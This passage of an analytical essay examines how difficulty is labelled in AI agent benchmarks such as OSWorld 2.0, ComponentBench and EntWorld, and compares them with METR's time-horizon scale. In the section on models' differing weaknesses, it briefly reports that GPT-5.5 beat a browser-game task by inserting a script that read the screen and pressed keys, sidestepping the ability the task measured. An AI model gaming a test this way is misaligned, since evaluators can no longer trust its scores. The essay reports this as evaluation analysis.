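|---|---|---|
| More than 2 hours (hard) | 38 | 76.3% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours (medium) | 61 | 57.4% |
| Less than 30 minutes (easy) | 9 | 44.4% |

Only one of the nine tasks that are easy for people is also easy for agents, based on task counts inferred from the published percentages. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this difference to what such tasks demand. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be.

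The paper contrasts these results with METR's finding that success on software tasks depends mainly on human time. On OSWorld 2.0, agents take more steps when a task takes people longer, but their scores don't follow human time as closely. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because with four hard tasks out of nine, the true share of hard tasks could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. A task's difficulty rating also depends on which models are tested. If three strong models score 0.45 on a task and two weak ones score 0.05, the average is 0.29 and the task is rated hard, but without the weak models it would be rated medium.

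When only complete solutions count, however, GPT-5.5 completed 24.0% of tasks estimated at under 45 minutes, 4.8% of those between 137 and 163 minutes, and none of the longer ones. A rough logistic fit to these results, using a typical time for each group, gives a slope of 0.6 to 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.3. The estimate is imprecise, but the slope is no weaker than METR's average for software.

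The larger difference from software may be the level of the curve. In the same fit, GPT-5.5's 50% horizon is around ten minutes, an extrapolation because few of the tasks are that short. METR's estimate for GPT-5, an earlier model, is about 2 hours and 17 minutes on mostly software-related tasks.

### Two steps for a person

The gap between people and agents is easier to see in very short tasks. Guan and colleagues found nine types of control in ComponentBench that people operate in two steps or fewer on average but agents operate successfully less than 60% of the time. The table shows five of them, with a date picker for comparison. The pass rates are averages over six models and four observation modes.

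| Control | Steps for a person | Agents' pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resizable table columns | 1.7 | 24.4% |
| Divider between two panels | 1.3 | 38.3% |
| Slider with two handles | 1.9 | 39.9% |
| Adjustable meter | 1.6 | 46.5% |
| Transparency slider | 1.5 | 50.0% |
| Date-and-time range picker | 10.5 | 48.9% |

Measured by step count, the date picker is far harder than the transparency slider, but agents pass both about half the time. One failed run shows why a single drag can be difficult. GPT-5.4 mini had to set a meter to 42%, but the bar was about 100 pixels wide, so each pixel changed the value by about one percentage point. The agent found the right meter immediately, then nudged it back and forth until it ran out of steps with the meter at about 28%. A person can watch the bar while dragging and stop at the right value, but the agent sees the result only after releasing the mouse.

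Guan and colleagues describe all nine as spatial manipulation, but the list includes the browser's standard drop-down menu, which requires no dragging. People take 1.4 steps to use it, and agents pass 53.1% of the time. One possible reason for the agents' failures is that the browser draws the open menu separately from the page, so an automated screenshot may not show it. In that case, the difficulty would come from the test setup rather than the menu.

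They found no control that was hard for people and easy for agents. The benchmark was very unlikely to contain one, because a person had to complete every task before it was included. Such tasks exist elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of retrieving information from texts that would take most people days to read.

Agents can also overtake people as they improve. Epoch AI reports that people scored about 73% on the original OSWorld, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems scored just over 40%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, which is above the human score on the original.

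### The same page in another observation mode

ComponentBench runs the same tasks in four observation modes. Besides the text tree and screenshots alone, one mode adds numbered labels to the elements in the screenshot. The fourth, Browser-Use, is a separate agent framework that combines screenshots with information from the page's code and can carry out up to four actions per turn. Guan and colleagues report these average pass rates by planned tier:

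| Planned tier | Text tree | Numbered labels | Screenshots alone | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 87.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 75.1% | 69.8% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 77.4% | 66.4% | 57.6% | 84.3% |
| 4 (hardest) | 71.4% | 59.4% | 49.5% | 80.4% |

The tiers keep their order in every mode, but the gaps between them change. From the easiest tier to the hardest, the odds of passing fall by a factor of 2.9 with the text tree and 5.0 with screenshots alone. If each task had the same Rasch difficulty in every mode, the two factors should be about the same, though not necessarily identical, because the pass rates are averages over many tasks and six models.

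Which of two kinds of task is harder can depend on how an agent operates the browser. With screenshots alone, agents pass 57.4% of drag-and-drop tasks and 46.4% of tasks in advanced editors, such as rich text or code editors. With Browser-Use, they pass 29.7% of the drag-and-drop tasks and 83.6% of the editor tasks. Guan and colleagues attribute the weakness on drag-and-drop to Browser-Use acting through the page's code, which can't reproduce a real drag. Greater overall ability can't explain the reversal, because it would raise both pass rates.

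How much each difficulty dimension matters also depends on the agent. The correlation between planned layering (how many menus or panels the agent must open) and failure is 0.29 with screenshots alone and 0.05 with Browser-Use. The paper's main text gives the screenshot figure for layering as 0.41, but its detailed table lists 0.41 for precision, so the main text probably contains a copying error. Browser-Use agents fail less often, which tends to lower every correlation, but the correlation for precision falls only from 0.41 to 0.33, so the larger drop for layering must have another cause as well. An agent that reads the page's code may not have to navigate the panels visually.

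Clutter can change which mode suits a model better. On pages without clutter, GPT-5.4 passes 86.1% of tasks with screenshots alone and 81.6% with the text tree. On pages with medium clutter, it passes 72.6% with screenshots alone and 82.3% with the text tree. Both modes use the same tasks at each clutter level, so differences between tasks alone can't explain why one mode beats the other. But cluttered pages may also have smaller or more closely spaced controls, so clutter may not be the only cause.

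EntWorld has a similar reversal between whole applications. Mo and colleagues trained an agent, EntAgent-RL, on tasks in business software. Its success rate on EspoCRM, the customer management system, is its highest on any system when it gets only the text tree (53.7%) and its lowest when it gets only screenshots (5.2%). EntWorld's query-based difficulty score is the same for both types of input.

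### Models that struggle with different tasks

Two models can have the same average score but different weaknesses. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both average 49.5% with partial credit. GPT-5.5 scores higher on the 45 tasks that require visual or spatial precision (51.2% to 43.9%). Opus 4.7 scores higher on tasks where the agent should ask the user for help (52.0% to 43.1%), though there are only six of these.

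A model may also avoid the difficulty that a label describes. On the six tasks with constantly moving screens, GPT-5.5 scored 57.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.7%. In one, a browser game, GPT-5.5 inserted a script that read the screen and pressed the keys, so its score on that task doesn't show whether it could have reacted in time from screenshots.

EntWorld appears to show a much larger contrast between models. Mo and colleagues group the results by the number of steps each task takes. The last two columns below compare the sum of each row with the model's overall success rate.

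| Model | Under 5 steps | 5 to 15 steps | Over 15 steps | Sum | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.0% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 49.8% | 47.61% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 9.5% | 14.1% | 10.9% | 34.5% | 34.51% |
| EntAgent-SFT | 8.8% | 16.2% | 25.6% | 50.6% | 50.57% |
| EntAgent-RL | 17.4% | 16.0% | 23.5% | 56.9% | 56.89% |

GPT-4.1's figure falls from 34.0% to 2.7% as tasks get longer, while EntAgent-RL's rises from 17.4% to 23.5%. Mo and colleagues describe these figures as success rates within each task-length group, but that can't be right. An overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so GPT-4.1's couldn't exceed its highest group rate of 34.0%, yet it is 47.61%.

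For three of the four models, the figures in the row add up to the overall rate, so each figure is probably the number of tasks the model passed in that length group as a share of *all* tasks. GPT-4.1's figures add up to about two points more than its overall rate, perhaps because they come from a different run. If the figures are shares of all tasks, a low one may only mean that the group contains few tasks, and Mo and colleagues don't give the group sizes.

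The table still puts limits on the sizes if every task has a fixed length. GPT-4.1 passed short tasks amounting to 34.0% of the benchmark, so at least 34.0% of the tasks must be short. By the same reasoning, at least 16.2% must be medium and at least 25.6% long. Short tasks can therefore make up at most 58.2% of the benchmark, and long ones at most 49.8%. This gives a range for each success rate:

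| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | At least 58% | 5% to 11% |
| EntAgent-RL | 30% to 51% | 47% to 92% |

Even after the correction, long tasks are very hard for GPT-4.1, while EntAgent-RL passes at least about half of them and probably passes them more often than short ones. This may be because EntAgent-RL was trained on EntWorld-style tasks.

Mo and colleagues describe task length as "the number of steps required to complete the task", which suggests that each task has a fixed length, but they don't say how they determined it. If they counted the steps in each agent's own runs, the same task could be short for one model and long for another. In that case, the ranges wouldn't be valid, and the table would mainly show that GPT-4.1 finishes its successful runs in fewer steps.

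### Weights that suit one kind of agent

If a dimension affects some agents more than others, the weights in a difficulty score also depend on the agent. In ComponentBench, layering's correlation with failure is about 70% as strong as precision's when agents use screenshots alone, but only 15% as strong with Browser-Use. Correlations aren't weights, but they can roughly stand in for them in an invented example. Suppose task A scores 4 for precision and 1 for layering, while task B scores 2 for precision and 4 for layering.

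| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot weights (1 and 0.7) | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Browser-Use weights (1 and 0.15) | 4.15 | 2.6 |

Task B is slightly harder with the first set of weights and much easier with the second. Averaging the two sets would produce a score that fits neither kind of agent well. A builder could instead keep the features fixed and estimate separate weights for each observation mode, but every task would then have several difficulty scores.

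Weights can also go out of date. If EntWorld's score had included the number of steps, GPT-4.1's results would have justified giving step count a large weight. For EntAgent-RL, the same weight could have put the tasks in the wrong order. A label or set of weights that fits today's agents may therefore apply only to one kind of agent at one time, even though the tasks don't change.

### The case for a scale that doesn't move

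A difficulty label is useful because it doesn't change with the agents. Suppose a builder relabels a benchmark every year so that "hard" always means the third of the tasks that current agents fail most often. Agents could improve a lot while their score on hard tasks stayed low, because tasks they learned to solve would lose the label. With fixed labels, a rise from 20% to 60% on hard tasks shows clear progress.

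METR's time horizon depends on this property. It places models released since 2019 on one scale of human time, even though the oldest and newest models have hardly any abilities in common. The scale can be useful even if its units are inaccurate. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

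The growth rate is more robust because an error that affects all tasks by the same factor cancels out. If METR had hired people who were twice as slow, every horizon would be twice as long, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel. For instance, if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would seem too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

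Pass rates on ComponentBench also support the reply, since they fall from each planned tier to the next in all four observation modes. Someone who uses Browser-Use can expect more failures on tasks from a higher tier. But the tier alone doesn't show that the agent is much more likely to fail at dragging a card across a board than at editing a document.
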